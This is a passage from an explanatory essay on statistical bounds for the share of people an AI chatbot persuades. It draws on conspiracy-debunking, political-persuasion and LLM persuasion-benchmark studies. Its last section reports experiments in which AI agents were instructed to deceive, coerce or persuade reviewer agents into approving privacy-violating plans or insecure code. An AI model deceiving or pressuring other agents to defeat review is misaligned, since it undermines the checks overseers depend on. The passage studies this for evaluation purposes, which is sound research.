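The control group's average rating fell by only 1 percent, which suggests a value near the top of the table. This isn't proof, because small rises among many people can offset large falls among a few. The public data include each participant's condition and both ratings, so anyone can calculate the share.

At any of these values, the conversation made a difference to roughly a fifth of believers or more. The psychologist Robbie Sutton called the study an important step forward, but he told the *Los Angeles Times* that it could equally be read as evidence that "there is more resistance than there is open-mindedness," since most participants kept their beliefs after hearing good rebuttals from a courteous chatbot.

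In 2026, the journal *Science* attached a warning to the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their exclusion criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The corrected samples contain 748 and 1,346 people, of whom 2,044 in total gave ratings both before and after. The reduction in belief is still about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

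Follow-up studies found similar results. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, tested whether the effect depended on participants knowing they were talking to an AI system. Belief fell whether or not they recognized it as one, according to the psychology news site PsyPost.

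The need for a control group is clearest on debunkbot.com, the public website for the researchers' chatbot, where every visitor gets the debunking conversation. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) found that 61 percent of the visitors who finished and shared their data became less certain of their theory, 23 percent didn't change and 17 percent became more certain. The 17 percent could reflect backlash, inconsistent answers or trolls, and the website offers no way to tell which. The 23 percent is also doubtful, because the rating slider starts at 50 and anyone who clicks through both times without moving it is counted as unchanged.

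In the 2026 experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues randomly assigned people to a model that argued for a theory or one that argued against it, with no neutral group. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.7 points in the first group and fell by 12.1 in the second. The 25.8-point gap between the groups is reliable because any drift common to both cancels out. But the finding that the model was about as good at promoting theories as at debunking them depends on drift being small. If ratings would have fallen by two points anyway, the true effects were 15.7 points up and 10.1 down. Regression to the mean was probably small, since participants chose theories they were unsure about and started near the middle of the scale.

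After debunking, 16 percent of people had moved 40 points or more, compared with 8 percent after promotion. Few people would move that far in one sitting for no reason, so the model probably caused nearly all of these changes.

### Giving each person both conditions

To address the problem that each person experiences only one condition, a researcher might give everyone both. In this crossover design, half the participants get the message and then the control condition, and the other half get them in reverse order. For example, Clifford and colleagues asked people about government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order.

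This can work reasonably well for two wordings of a question, but it works badly for arguments, because people can't go back to not having heard one. Suppose the congestion-charge chatbot would raise support from 40 to 50 percent, and its effect lasts. Among people who talk to it first, support is 50 percent after that conversation and still 50 percent after a later neutral chat. Everyone the chatbot won over says yes both times, so they look as if they supported the charge all along. Among people who have the neutral chat first, support rises from 40 to 50 percent, but this is another before-and-after study, in which the first answer may not equal the later Y(0).

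Even the average effect comes out wrong. Liu and Zhang show that pooling the two halves of a crossover experiment gives

pooled estimate = τ + δ / 2

where τ is the average treatment effect and δ is the carryover gap, meaning the average carryover from getting the control condition first minus the average carryover from getting the message first. Here τ is 10 points. The neutral chat leaves nothing behind and the chatbot leaves 10 points, so δ is −10 and the pooled estimate is 5 points, half the true effect.

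We can estimate the average effect correctly if the average carryover is the same in both orders, even if carryover is large for individual people. In Liu and Zhang's model, the difference between one person's two answers is the effect of the message plus any drift in that person's opinion plus any carryover. To tell who was persuaded, and so calculate the persuasion rate, we would have to make the much stronger assumption that neither drift nor carryover changes anybody's answer.

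Researchers often test for carryover and pool the data if they don't find any. Liu and Zhang show how little this test can detect. In the welfare experiment they used, the wording changed answers by 0.278 points on a three-point scale. They lowered the second answers of one half of the participants by 0.20 points, and the test still did not detect the change. Waiting for the message to wear off doesn't solve the problem either. The conspiracy conversations still had an effect after two months, and the longer researchers wait, the more people's opinions change for other reasons.

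### Asking people whether the message persuaded them

Participants who are asked whether the chatbot changed their minds compare their current opinion with the one they remember holding before. Even with a perfect memory, they can report only their baseline answer, which may differ from Y(0), the answer they would have given later without the chatbot. Someone who would have come to support the charge anyway, for example after another traffic jam, cannot observe that.

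People may also say they agree because they want to be polite or to finish. Dollman found that many of the shortest messages visitors typed to DebunkBot were like "ok", "sure" or "i agree". A company that searched its chat logs for such phrases would count some people as persuaded who only wanted to leave.

People's opinions of the arguments are also a poor guide to who was persuaded. In the first conspiracy experiment of 2026, people rated the arguments for a theory at 4.11 out of 5 on average and the arguments against one at 3.84. They also said the model arguing for a theory had told them more that was new. Yet Costello and colleagues found no significant difference in how far the two models moved beliefs, and the model arguing against a theory produced twice as many very large changes.

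A researcher using self-reports can at least ask the control group the same question. If 6 percent of people who have just discussed cats and dogs say the conversation changed their minds about the congestion charge, the same answer from 20 percent of the people the chatbot tried to persuade is weaker evidence of persuasion than it first seemed. Subtracting one figure from the other would still only compare how many people in each group say they changed their minds.

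## How far can the range be narrowed without assuming away backlash?

A person's baseline answer predicts Y(0) well enough to remove most of the range, although it can't be treated as equal to Y(0). Many AI persuasion experiments already collect baseline answers.

### Dividing the audience first

Suppose the researchers in the congestion-charge experiment asked all 1,000 participants for their opinion beforehand, and 600 opposed the charge while 400 supported it. Among the initial opponents, 5 percent of the control group and 20 percent of the chatbot group support the charge at the end. Among the initial supporters, the figures are 92.5 and 95 percent. Overall support is still 40 percent in the control group (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.925 = 0.40) and 50 percent in the chatbot group (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.50).

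The bounds hold within any group that the coin flip divides, so we can apply them separately to opponents and supporters. In each group, the share won over is at least p1 − p0 (or zero, if support falls) and at most the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0.

| Baseline opinion | People | Lowest share won over | Highest share won over | People won over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 600 | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.20 | 90 to 120 |
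| Supported | 400 | 0.95 − 0.925 = 0.025 | 1 − 0.925 = 0.075 | 10 to 30 |

Altogether, the chatbot persuaded between 100 and 150 people, or 10 to 15 percent of the audience. Without it, 600 people would not have supported the charge, so θ is between 100/600 and 150/600, or 17 to 25 percent. With the undivided data, the range was 17 to 83 percent.

The chatbot could have pushed away at most 50 of the 400 people who would have supported the charge without it. Of those 400, 370 supported the charge from the start. Only 20 of the original supporters no longer supported it after the conversation, so the chatbot pushed away at most 20 of the 370. The other 30 were initially opponents, and it could have pushed away all of them. This rules out a persuasion rate of 83 percent, which would require the chatbot to push away all 400.

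For any number of groups, the share of all people won over, w, satisfies

Σ s × max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ w ≤ Σ s × min(p1, 1 − p0)

where s is a group's share of the audience, p0 and p1 are that group's own rates, and Σ means adding up over the groups. Dividing by the overall 1 − p0 gives θ.

The gap between the two limits in a group is the smallest of p0, p1, 1 − p0 and 1 − p1, which is 0.05 for both groups here. A group therefore adds little uncertainty if nearly everyone in it gives the same answer, whether for or against. So it helps to divide people by a characteristic that predicts their answers, even if it has nothing to do with how easily they change their minds. Dividing the audience by age helps only if older and younger people disagree about the charge, and dividing it at random doesn't help.

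The lower bound can also improve if the message moves different groups in opposite directions. Suppose half the audience drives to work. Support falls from 40 to 30 percent among the 500 drivers and rises from 40 to 70 percent among the 500 non-drivers. Overall support still rises from 40 to 50 percent, but the chatbot must have won over at least 150 non-drivers, which makes θ at least 25 percent instead of 17. It must also have pushed away at least 50 drivers.

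We can only group people by characteristics that the message can't affect, so in practice we measure them before people see it. If we grouped people by how long they stayed in the chat, those who left early might be the ones the message annoyed, and we couldn't identify the matching people in the control group.

### Using many characteristics at once

Researchers often know dozens of things about each participant, and dividing people by all of them would leave hardly anyone in each group. They could instead use a statistical model to predict each person's chance of supporting the charge with and without the chatbot, then calculate the bounds from those predictions. But if the model is bad, the bounds can be wrong too. Ji, Lei and Spector (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects*, found a way to use the predictions that keeps the bounds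 valid even when the predictions are inaccurate.

Ji and colleagues' method covers many kinds of outcome, but it is fairly simple for a yes-or-no answer. Among people with the same characteristics, the share won over can't exceed either p1 or 1 − p0. Both ceilings are valid regardless of the predictions, which are used only to choose which ceiling to apply to which people. The researchers then estimate the average of the chosen ceilings from the answers people actually gave.

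In the congestion-charge example, the right choice is p1 for the opponents and 1 − p0 for the supporters, which gives the upper limit of 15 percent of the audience. Choosing p1 for everyone gives 50 percent, the limit from the undivided data. A terrible model might get both choices backwards, giving 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 95 percent. That limit is valid but useless, since only 60 percent of the audience was available to win over. The lower bound works similarly, except that the predictions determine whether to use p1 − p0 or zero.

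If researchers chose and measured the ceilings on the same people, they would tend to pick whichever ceiling happened to be low in that sample. To avoid this, Ji and colleagues fit the model on one part of the sample, measure the ceilings on the rest, and then swap the parts so that everyone's data count.

They tried the method on the experiment with free *Washington Post* subscriptions, this time with turnout as the outcome. The data cover 2,400 people in Prince William County, Virginia, and θ is the share of would-be non-voters whom the offer caused to vote in November 2006. The researchers had recorded 43 characteristics beforehand, including whether people had voted in earlier elections.

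| Prediction model | Lowest θ | Highest θ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 96.6% |
| Ridge regression | 3.8% | 36.5% |
| Random forest | 0.3% | 41.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0% | 40.9% |

All three models cut the upper bound by more than half. The lower bound falls here because the models are imperfect and the sample is finite. With unlimited data and a perfect model, using more characteristics could never reduce it.

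Putting the predictions straight into the formula gave much larger lower bounds, 15.8 percent with the random forest and 19.2 percent with nearest neighbours. Ji and colleagues consider these implausible because the offer raised turnout by only 2.9 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A noisy model predicts that the offer raises turnout for some people and lowers it for others, even if the offer has no effect. The formula then adds up the imaginary gains and counts the imaginary losses as zero.

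The range narrows more when people are more predictable. Voting is a habit, and the best model explained about half the variation in turnout. When Ji and colleagues reanalyzed a job-search experiment in South Africa, the range for the effect on working hours shrank only to about 60 percent of its former width. Political opinions should be closer to the voting case if the survey asks for them beforehand.

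### Chatbots that argue against people's own views

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, all since replaced by newer ones. In the first experiment, in August 2025, chatbots argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges or against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The placebo group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page. For the tuition issue, another group watched a 43-second campaign advertisement with a human speaker.

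The researchers reduced participants' answers on a five-point scale to 1 or 0. On tuition, any degree of support counted as 1, and opposition or indifference counted as 0. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the advertisement by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. An advertisement from an earlier study had an effect of 5.9 points after the researchers reweighted that study's participants to resemble the new ones.

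If we treat the tuition advertisement as the "without" condition, the chatbots persuaded at least 6.8 percent of the people the advertisement would have left unconvinced. Some of that may be due to the length of the conversations, which could last more than eight minutes, rather than the chatbots' skill.

The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Participants first gave their views, with no neutral option, and each chatbot then argued against the view the person gave, so the results are already divided by baseline opinion. The largest effect was among opponents of in-state tuition, where Claude raised support by 31.4 points.

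To turn this into a range, we need the share of opponents who supported in-state tuition after the placebo video. Chen and colleagues list each model's difference from the placebo group rather than the level of support in each group, so the table below uses two assumed values for that share.

| Model | Rise in support among opponents | θ if 5% of the placebo group switched | θ if 10% did |
|---|---|---|---|
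| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 points | 33–38% | 35–46% |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 points | 27–32% | 28–39% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 points | 24–29% | 25–36% |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 points | 20–25% | 21–32% |

Whatever the placebo rate was, Claude's persuasion rate among these opponents was at least 31.4 percent, apart from sampling error. The upper bounds are low because few opponents would have switched anyway. The range is wider for the first experiment, where the chatbots argued for tuition to both supporters and opponents. If 40 percent of that placebo group supported tuition (another assumption), θ for the whole audience would be between 34 and 100 percent. That experiment also recorded people's views beforehand, so anyone with the individual answers could separate supporters from opponents and narrow the range.

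Some participants never gave a final answer, and people irritated by a chatbot may be more likely to quit, but the missing answers don't change the range much here. In the second experiment, 2.8 percent of those assigned to Claude have no outcome. Suppose the share is the same among opponents of tuition, no answers are missing from the placebo group, and 5 percent of that group switched. If none of the missing people supported tuition, the lower bound would fall from 33 to 32 percent, and if all of them did, the upper bound would rise from 38 to 40 percent.

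The chatbots had less success arguing against in-state tuition. Among people who initially supported it, the effect ranged from 4.9 points for Grok to 9.1 for GPT-5. A persuasion rate for these people depends heavily on how neutral answers are counted, because a supporter who becomes neutral no longer supports the policy but doesn't oppose it either. Chen and colleagues also point out that the two directions involve different people, so the gap may be due to differences between the people as much as between the arguments.

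### How much backlash would change the conclusion?

When the range is still too wide, a researcher can ask how much backlash a conclusion could survive. Since θ = (p1 − p0 + b) / (1 − p0), the backlash share needed for the persuasion rate to reach some value t is

b = t × (1 − p0) − (p1 − p0)

For the congestion-charge experiment, this gives:

| Backlash share b | Would-be supporters pushed away | Persuasion rate θ |
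|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 17% |
| 2% | 1 in 20 | 20% |
| 5% | 1 in 8 | 25% |
| 20% | Half | 50% |
| 40% | All | 83% |

The middle column matters most to someone judging which rows are believable. A backlash share of 20 percent sounds moderate until we notice that it requires the chatbot to turn half of the people who would have supported the charge against it or into doubters. (Dividing the audience by baseline opinion rules out everything below the 5 percent row anyway.)

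When the two rates are fixed, backlash can only raise θ. A claim that the chatbot persuaded at least a sixth of the available people therefore doesn't need this analysis, but a claim that it persuaded few of them does. Suppose a company reports that its model persuades fewer than 20 percent of unconvinced people, based on support of 40 percent without the model and 50 percent with it, and assuming no backlash. The claim is false if the model pushed away one in 20 of the people who would have been supporters without it, and I doubt many researchers would rule that out.

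Comparisons between models can hold up under more backlash. Claude raised support for in-state tuition by 6.2 points more than Gemini did among the same kind of people, so Gemini's persuasion rate could match Claude's only if Gemini put off at least 6.2 percentage points more of them than Claude did. If 5 percent of the placebo group switched, that is impossible, because Gemini could put off at most 5 percent. If 10 percent switched, Gemini would have had to put off at least 62 percent of these people, even if Claude put off none. Sampling error is a bigger threat to this ranking, because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, at 26.9 to 35.9 points for Claude and 20.8 to 29.6 for Gemini.

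### When people choose whether to listen

Everything so far relies on random assignment. If people decide for themselves whether to talk to a chatbot, the difference between users and non-users reflects both the chatbot's effect and whatever led some people to use it.

Jun and Lee (2026), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, faced a similar problem with televised election debates. They used surveys that Le Pennec and Pons had assembled around 56 debates in seven countries. The surveys asked people how they intended to vote and, after the election, how they had voted. Jun and Lee took 42,136 responses from within three days of a debate. Their outcome was whether a person's stated intention matched the eventual vote, with undecided people counted as not matching. They counted people as treated if the surveys reached them on the day of the debate or after it.

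Jun and Lee replaced random assignment with an assumption called monotone treatment selection, which here means that people surveyed later would have been at least as likely to match as people surveyed earlier, whether or not there was a debate. This is plausible because voters settle on a candidate as the election approaches. The raw difference between the groups then equals or overstates the debate's effect. Jun and Lee also assumed no backlash, meaning that a debate never confuses a voter whose stated choice would otherwise have matched. Voters who switch candidates because of the debate don't violate this assumption, because a survey after the debate records their new choice.

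About 79.9 percent of people matched before the debates and 80.6 percent after them. Under the two assumptions, the rescaled difference of 3.4 percent is an upper bound on θ. The lower bound is zero because the approach of election day could explain the whole difference. In an experiment with possible backlash, the rescaled difference is instead a lower bound on θ.

This looks like strong evidence that debates persuade few people, but it depends on the no-backlash assumption. Jun and Lee also derive the upper bound without it:

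θ ≤ P(Y=1 | D=1) / [P(Y=1, D=1) + P(Y=0, D=0)]

where D is 1 for people surveyed after the debate and Y is 1 for those who matched. With the shares they report, the right-hand side is about 1.5, so θ could be anything up to 100 percent. The no-backlash assumption is no use by itself either. They prove that without random assignment or an assumption about selection, it leaves the whole range from 0 to 100 percent.

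Tian and Pearl showed in 2000 that data on people's own choices are more useful when combined with an experiment. Suppose we also observe 1,000 similar people who choose for themselves whether to use the congestion-charge chatbot. Of the 500 who open it, 400 support the charge afterwards. Of the 500 who don't open it, 50 support the charge.

The experiment tells us that 400 of the 1,000 would support the charge if nobody used the chatbot. We have just seen that 50 of them are non-users, so the other 350 must be users. Similarly, 500 would support it if everybody used the chatbot, and 400 of them are users, which leaves 100 non-users. We now know both rates for each group:

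| | People | Support without the chatbot | Support with it | Won over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would open the chatbot | 500 | 350 | 400 | 50 to 150 |
| Would not open it | 500 | 50 | 100 | 50 to 100 |

The total is between 100 and 250 people, so θ is between 17 and 42 percent. This is the same method as dividing people by baseline opinion, except that the groups are defined by what people would choose. Adding the two groups' limits gives exactly Tian and Pearl's bounds on the share won over. The range narrows because supporters were much more likely to open the chatbot, and it would narrow just as much if they had been much less likely to.

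An AI company could try this with its usage data and its own experiment, but it would also need to survey non-users. The people in the experiment would have to be similar to those outside it, and using the chatbot would have to mean the same thing in both groups. Someone who opens the chatbot out of curiosity may talk for an hour, while a paid participant may stop after ten minutes. The subtraction doesn't work if those conversations have different effects.

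### People who moved without changing sides

A persuasion rate doesn't count anyone who moves along a scale without crossing the cut-off. We can't observe the share of people who moved towards the persuader's position either, but we can put bounds on it. In 2010, Fan and Park worked out how to estimate these bounds, which statisticians call Makarov bounds.

Suppose participants rate the congestion charge from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), and their answers are as follows.

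| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| With the chatbot | 15% | 20% | 15% | 30% | 20% |

Counting 4 and 5 as support gives the familiar 40 and 50 percent. But the share answering 2 or higher rises from 70 to 85 percent, so at least 15 percent of people must have moved up from a 1. In general, the lower bound is the largest difference between the two groups at any cut-off.

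The upper bound on the share of the audience who moved up is 80 percent. Without the chatbot, 40 percent would answer 4 or 5, and they can move up only by ending on 5. Only 20 percent of people end there, so at least 20 percent of the audience didn't move up.

This lower bound is always at least as high as the one from the average shift, because that one averages the differences at all the cut-offs. Here the average rating rises by 0.45 points on a scale four points long, or about 11 percent of its length. Among opponents of in-state tuition, Claude raised the average rating by 0.963 points, or 24 percent of the scale's length. It also raised the share expressing support by 31.4 percentage points, so at least 31.4 percent of these people moved up the scale.

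Grouping people by their baseline answers also narrows these bounds, which Ji and colleagues say their method can estimate. Tian and Pearl gave formulas that combine experimental and observational data for outcomes with two values, and *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) does the same for outcomes with more than two.

### Confidence intervals for a range

Both ends of a range are estimates, each with its own sampling error. Imbens and Manski (2004) pointed out that a 95 percent confidence interval meant to cover the true value of θ, rather than the entire range, usually doesn't need to extend each end by the ordinary 1.96 standard errors. If the range is wide and θ is at its lower end, the interval can realistically miss θ only by starting too high. The whole 5 percent chance of error can then go on that side, so 1.645 standard errors are enough.

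If the range is very narrow, the interval could miss θ on either side, and the multiplier has to rise towards 1.96. Jun and Lee use this approach to estimate the shares of voters who would match, or fail to match, with or without a debate. The multiplier c solves

Φ(c + Δ / SE) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, Δ is the estimated width of the range, and SE is the larger of the two standard errors. If the range has no width, c is 1.96. It is about 1.77 when the range is half a standard error wide and 1.68 when it is one standard error wide. For the debates' persuasion rate, the lower end is fixed at zero and needs no estimate, so Jun and Lee extend only the upper end, from 3.4 to 7.9 percent.

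With 1,000 participants in the congestion-charge experiment, half in each condition, both ends of the undivided range have a standard error of about 4.8 points, so the range of 17 to 83 percent becomes a confidence interval of 9 to 91 percent. Dividing the participants by baseline opinion lowers the standard errors to about 2.9 and 2.5 points, because people's earlier views explain much of the variation in their answers. The range of 17 to 25 percent then becomes an interval of 12 to 29 percent. Without the baseline question, even a million participants would leave a range of 17 to 83 percent.

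These intervals assume that the researcher chose the groups in advance. Someone who tries 20 ways of dividing the audience and reports the narrowest range will tend to pick one that is too narrow by chance. In the newspaper experiment, Ji and colleagues took the best limits from several models and widened the margin of error to account for choosing among them. The resulting range was 5.6 to 36.5 percent, with confidence limits of 0 and 41.2 percent.

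## Do simulated listeners solve the problem?

In many evaluations, one language model tries to persuade another instead of a person. This is cheap, and it lets researchers test scams and lies that would be unethical to try on the public. It also seems to remove the obstacle behind all these bounds, which is that researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the message. With a simulated listener, they can make a copy and give the message to only one of the two.

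### Running the same listener twice

Suppose we write descriptions of 1,000 city residents and have a language model play each one. We run each simulated resident once with the chatbot's arguments for the congestion charge and once with a neutral chat, then ask both copies whether they support the charge. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the two answers are Y(1) and Y(0), so we can sort the residents into the four types and calculate θ directly. We don't need to assume anything about backlash, because we can see which residents the chatbot turned against the charge.

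Language models usually have some randomness, though, because they calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then draw one. Researchers can largely remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model pick the most probable token each time. But a resident who leans 51 to 49 against the charge then always opposes it, and an argument that shifts this to 51 to 49 in favor counts as a complete conversion. If the persuader's output is still random, Y(1) is also only the resident's answer after one particular conversation.

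### Shared and independent seeds

With the randomness left on, θ depends on how the researcher links the two runs, just as it depends for people on whether the same luck affects both answers. In the earlier case, everyone has a 40 percent chance of supporting the charge without the arguments and a 50 percent chance with them. Suppose the computer produces each answer by drawing a number between 0 and 1. A starting number called the seed fixes the draws, so two runs with the same seed can use the same draw, u, while a run with a different seed gets its own draw, v.

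| Link between the runs | Yes without the arguments if | Yes with them if | Won over | Pushed away | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same draw | u is below 0.4 | u is below 0.5 | 10% | 0% | 17% |
| Separate draws | u is below 0.4 | v is below 0.5 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Same draw, used in reverse | u is below 0.4 | u is above 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 83% |

The residents have the same probabilities in every row, but θ covers the whole range that the experiment on people did not rule out. The third row is contrived, but the first two are ordinary ways to run an evaluation.

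Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make the same point about generated text. A model's probabilities don't specify how to draw from them, and two sampling methods can produce the same probabilities yet imply different texts that the model would have written under other conditions. They use the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number from a particular bell-like distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Reusing the same random numbers while changing something else gives the counterfactual text. They justify this choice by its simplicity and long use in research on decisions, and acknowledge that other methods exist.

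For a one-word yes or no, using shared random numbers gives the first row of the table. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, note that this method has a property called counterfactual stability. Roughly, if the sampler picks a token, it would still pick that token if the token became more probable. The default sampler in PyTorch, a popular AI software library, works this way. So if the arguments raise every resident's chance of saying yes, a shared seed guarantees that no resident switches from yes to no. The no-backlash assumption then holds because of the sampler, so we learn nothing about how listeners react to arguments.

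A shared seed still helps us estimate the average effect, which doesn't depend on the link. In the example, the difference between a resident's two answers has a variance of 0.09 with the same draw and 0.49 with separate draws, so a shared seed gives the same precision with fewer than a fifth as many runs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that it reduced the number of runs needed by up to 75 percent when they compared models on standard tests.

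Long conversations make the link harder to define. If one copy has written 600 tokens by the time we ask about the charge and the other has written 400, they have used different numbers of random draws, so their answers will depend on different random numbers unless we reset the seed before the question. Researchers can also start from a finished text, work out random numbers that would have produced it, and reuse them. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this to student writing and treats the recovered randomness as an adjustable control over how closely the new text resembles the original. An evaluator who adjusted a listener's answers this way would be changing θ.

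A better use of the copies is to run each resident many times under both conditions. Suppose one resident supports the charge in 2 percent of runs without the arguments and 97 percent with them. However we pair runs from the two conditions, the arguments persuade this resident in 95 to 97 percent of pairs. This applies the method of dividing the audience to groups of one, which is impossible with people. The range for the persuasion rate is narrow when most residents are nearly certain of their answers, but the method leaves it at 17 to 83 percent when every resident has a 40 percent chance of supporting the charge without the arguments and a 50 percent chance with them.

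### What the automated scores measure

Few evaluations use these possibilities. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests to a common setup, and the four below show how far the usual scores are from θ.

| Test | Score | What it would take to get θ |
|---|---|---|
| False Claim | Share of answers that match a false claim | The same questions without the message |
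| Subjective Opinion | Change in stance, divided by the room left to move | A cut-off for support, and a neutral conversation |
| MakeMePay | Average dollars donated out of 100 | The share of listeners who pay anything |
| MakeMeSay | Share of games in which the listener says a codeword unawares | How often the word comes up in ordinary chat |

False Claim comes from *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A persuader writes a paragraph arguing, for example, that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris, when he worked in Munich, and the listener then says where Roth worked. The success rate is p1, the treated rate. It is close to θ if the listener would almost never give the false answer without reading the paragraph. With a success rate of 30 percent, θ is between 29 and 30 percent if the control rate is 1 percent, but between 18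 and 35 percent if the control rate is 15 percent. Paris is a plausible guess for a listener that knows nothing about Roth, whereas Thai is not a plausible guess for the language of a British artists' society, which is another of the false claims.

The test doesn't check this, because Ju and colleagues define success only by the listener's answer after the message. In their "no strategy" baseline, the persuader still argues for the falsehood, but without an assigned tactic. In that condition, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 29 percent of the claims and Falcon 3 7B accepted 68 percent. Each model acted as its own persuader, so these figures reflect both how well it argues and how easily it gives in. Dementaviciute and colleagues avoid this problem by using GPT-4.1 mini as the listener for every persuader.

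Subjective Opinion most resembles the rescaled average effect. The listener rates a claim from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation, and a move from 2 to 3 scores a third because it covers one of the three points available. Like that ratio, the average score doesn't show how many listeners were persuaded. A fall is divided by the number of points below the starting rating, so a listener who drops from 2 to 1 scores −1. If one listener goes from 2 to 3 and another from 2 to 1, their average rating doesn't change, but their average score is −0.33.

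This is a before-and-after measure, and models can change their stance without being persuaded. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) compared several persuasion tactics with no tactic. GPT and Mistral listeners showed more lasting changes of stance with the tactics than without them, but a Llama listener showed the most lasting changes without any.

In MakeMePay, a game from OpenAI, the persuader plays a con artist and the listener has $100. As with the gifts to Save the Children, the average amount doesn't show how many listeners gave anything. Compared with making no request, θ is the share of listeners who pay anything, since nobody would pay without being asked. To find θ compared with an honest charity appeal, we would also need to know how often listeners give to that appeal.

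MakeMeSay, also from OpenAI, tests whether a persuader can get a listener to say a secret codeword, not adopt a position. The persuader wins if the listener says the word before the persuader does and then can't identify it as the codeword. The score counts only these wins, though some listeners might have said the word anyway. "Harbor", for example, may well come up in any long chat about seaside holidays. If it comes up in 10 percent of ordinary chats and the persuader wins 40 percent of games, then θ is between 33 and 44 percent.

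Dementaviciute and colleagues classify False Claim, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay as absolute scores, meaning outcomes with no baseline to compare them with. A fourth absolute test, Benign Request, shows why that can matter. When its listener had no instruction to resist, it agreed to almost every request, so a high acceptance rate would have told us little about the persuader. (The test has a judge model rate the attempt instead.)

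### Which model is the most persuasive?

Dementaviciute and colleagues ran all nine tests on the same fifteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Seven of the models came first on at least one test. The average rank correlation between the eight tests that gave reliable results was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Among the five most advanced models, it was zero. Repeating the measurements gave similar scores, so random noise probably doesn't explain the low correlations.

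Adding control rates wouldn't remove the disagreement, because persuaders that share a control rate stay in the same order after rescaling. Part of the disagreement comes from refusals, which the researchers scored as zero. Excluding refused or empty attempts raised the average correlation to 0.34. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but it refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay. Other refusals were harder to spot, as in False Claim, where GPT-5.6 Sol rarely declined outright but in 64 percent of its paragraphs corrected the falsehood it was supposed to defend.

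When the listener would almost never comply unprompted, and a refusal persuades nobody, the persuasion rate is roughly

θ ≈ share of tasks attempted × success rate when attempting

GPT-5.6 Sol argued for the false claim in about 36 percent of its paragraphs and succeeded with 91 percent of those, so its θ is about 33 percent. A model that always tried and succeeded at the median rate of 63 percent would score almost twice as high, even though it succeeds less often when it tries. θ is the figure needed to assess the model as released, but someone worried that users will find a way around the refusals needs the 91 percent success rate.

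A single "persuasion rate" for a model therefore means little, even if every test measured θ exactly. Averaging the nine tests wouldn't help much, because a different selection of tasks could change which model ranks first.

### When the listener really is an AI agent

For some risks, the listener in real life is a language model. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether one AI agent could get another to approve something it should reject: a plan that broke privacy rules, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered method. They told the first agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer, and compared the reviewer's approvals with and without that instruction.

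Some agents refuse an instruction to persuade, and others argue their case without one. Smith and colleagues therefore estimate the instruction's effect across all runs, and again in only the runs where the agent tried to persuade and broke no other rule. The second estimate can mislead because agents may be more likely to try when the case is easy. A third estimate keeps every run and divides the instruction's effect by the resulting increase in attempts, much as the Fox News study divided by the increase in viewers. For persuasion, that is 0.190 / 0.931, or 20.4 points.

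The last column of the table gives θ for the instruction, calculated from a baseline approval rate of about 8 percent without accounting for sampling error.

| Instruction | Effect of being told | Effect in runs with an attempt | Effect of attempting, from all runs | Range for θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 points | 17.7 points | 20.4 points | 21–29% |
| Deceive | 31.2 points | 35.5 points | 41.7 points | 34–43% |
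| Coerce | 5.7 points | 15.0 points | 9.5 points | 6–15% |

The third estimate needs an assumption also called monotonicity, this time about the persuader: no agent would attempt persuasion without the instruction but refrain with it. Only about 5 percent of agents tried to persuade without the instruction, so this is easy to accept. The assumption allows for reviewers who reject because of the persuasion attempt, since the estimate is an average effect that subtracts them from those who were persuaded. Converting this average into a persuasion rate would also require the no-backlash assumption about reviewers, or bounds. In one combination of agents and task, the instruction to persuade significantly lowered approvals, so it must have lost some approvals that the agent would otherwise have won.

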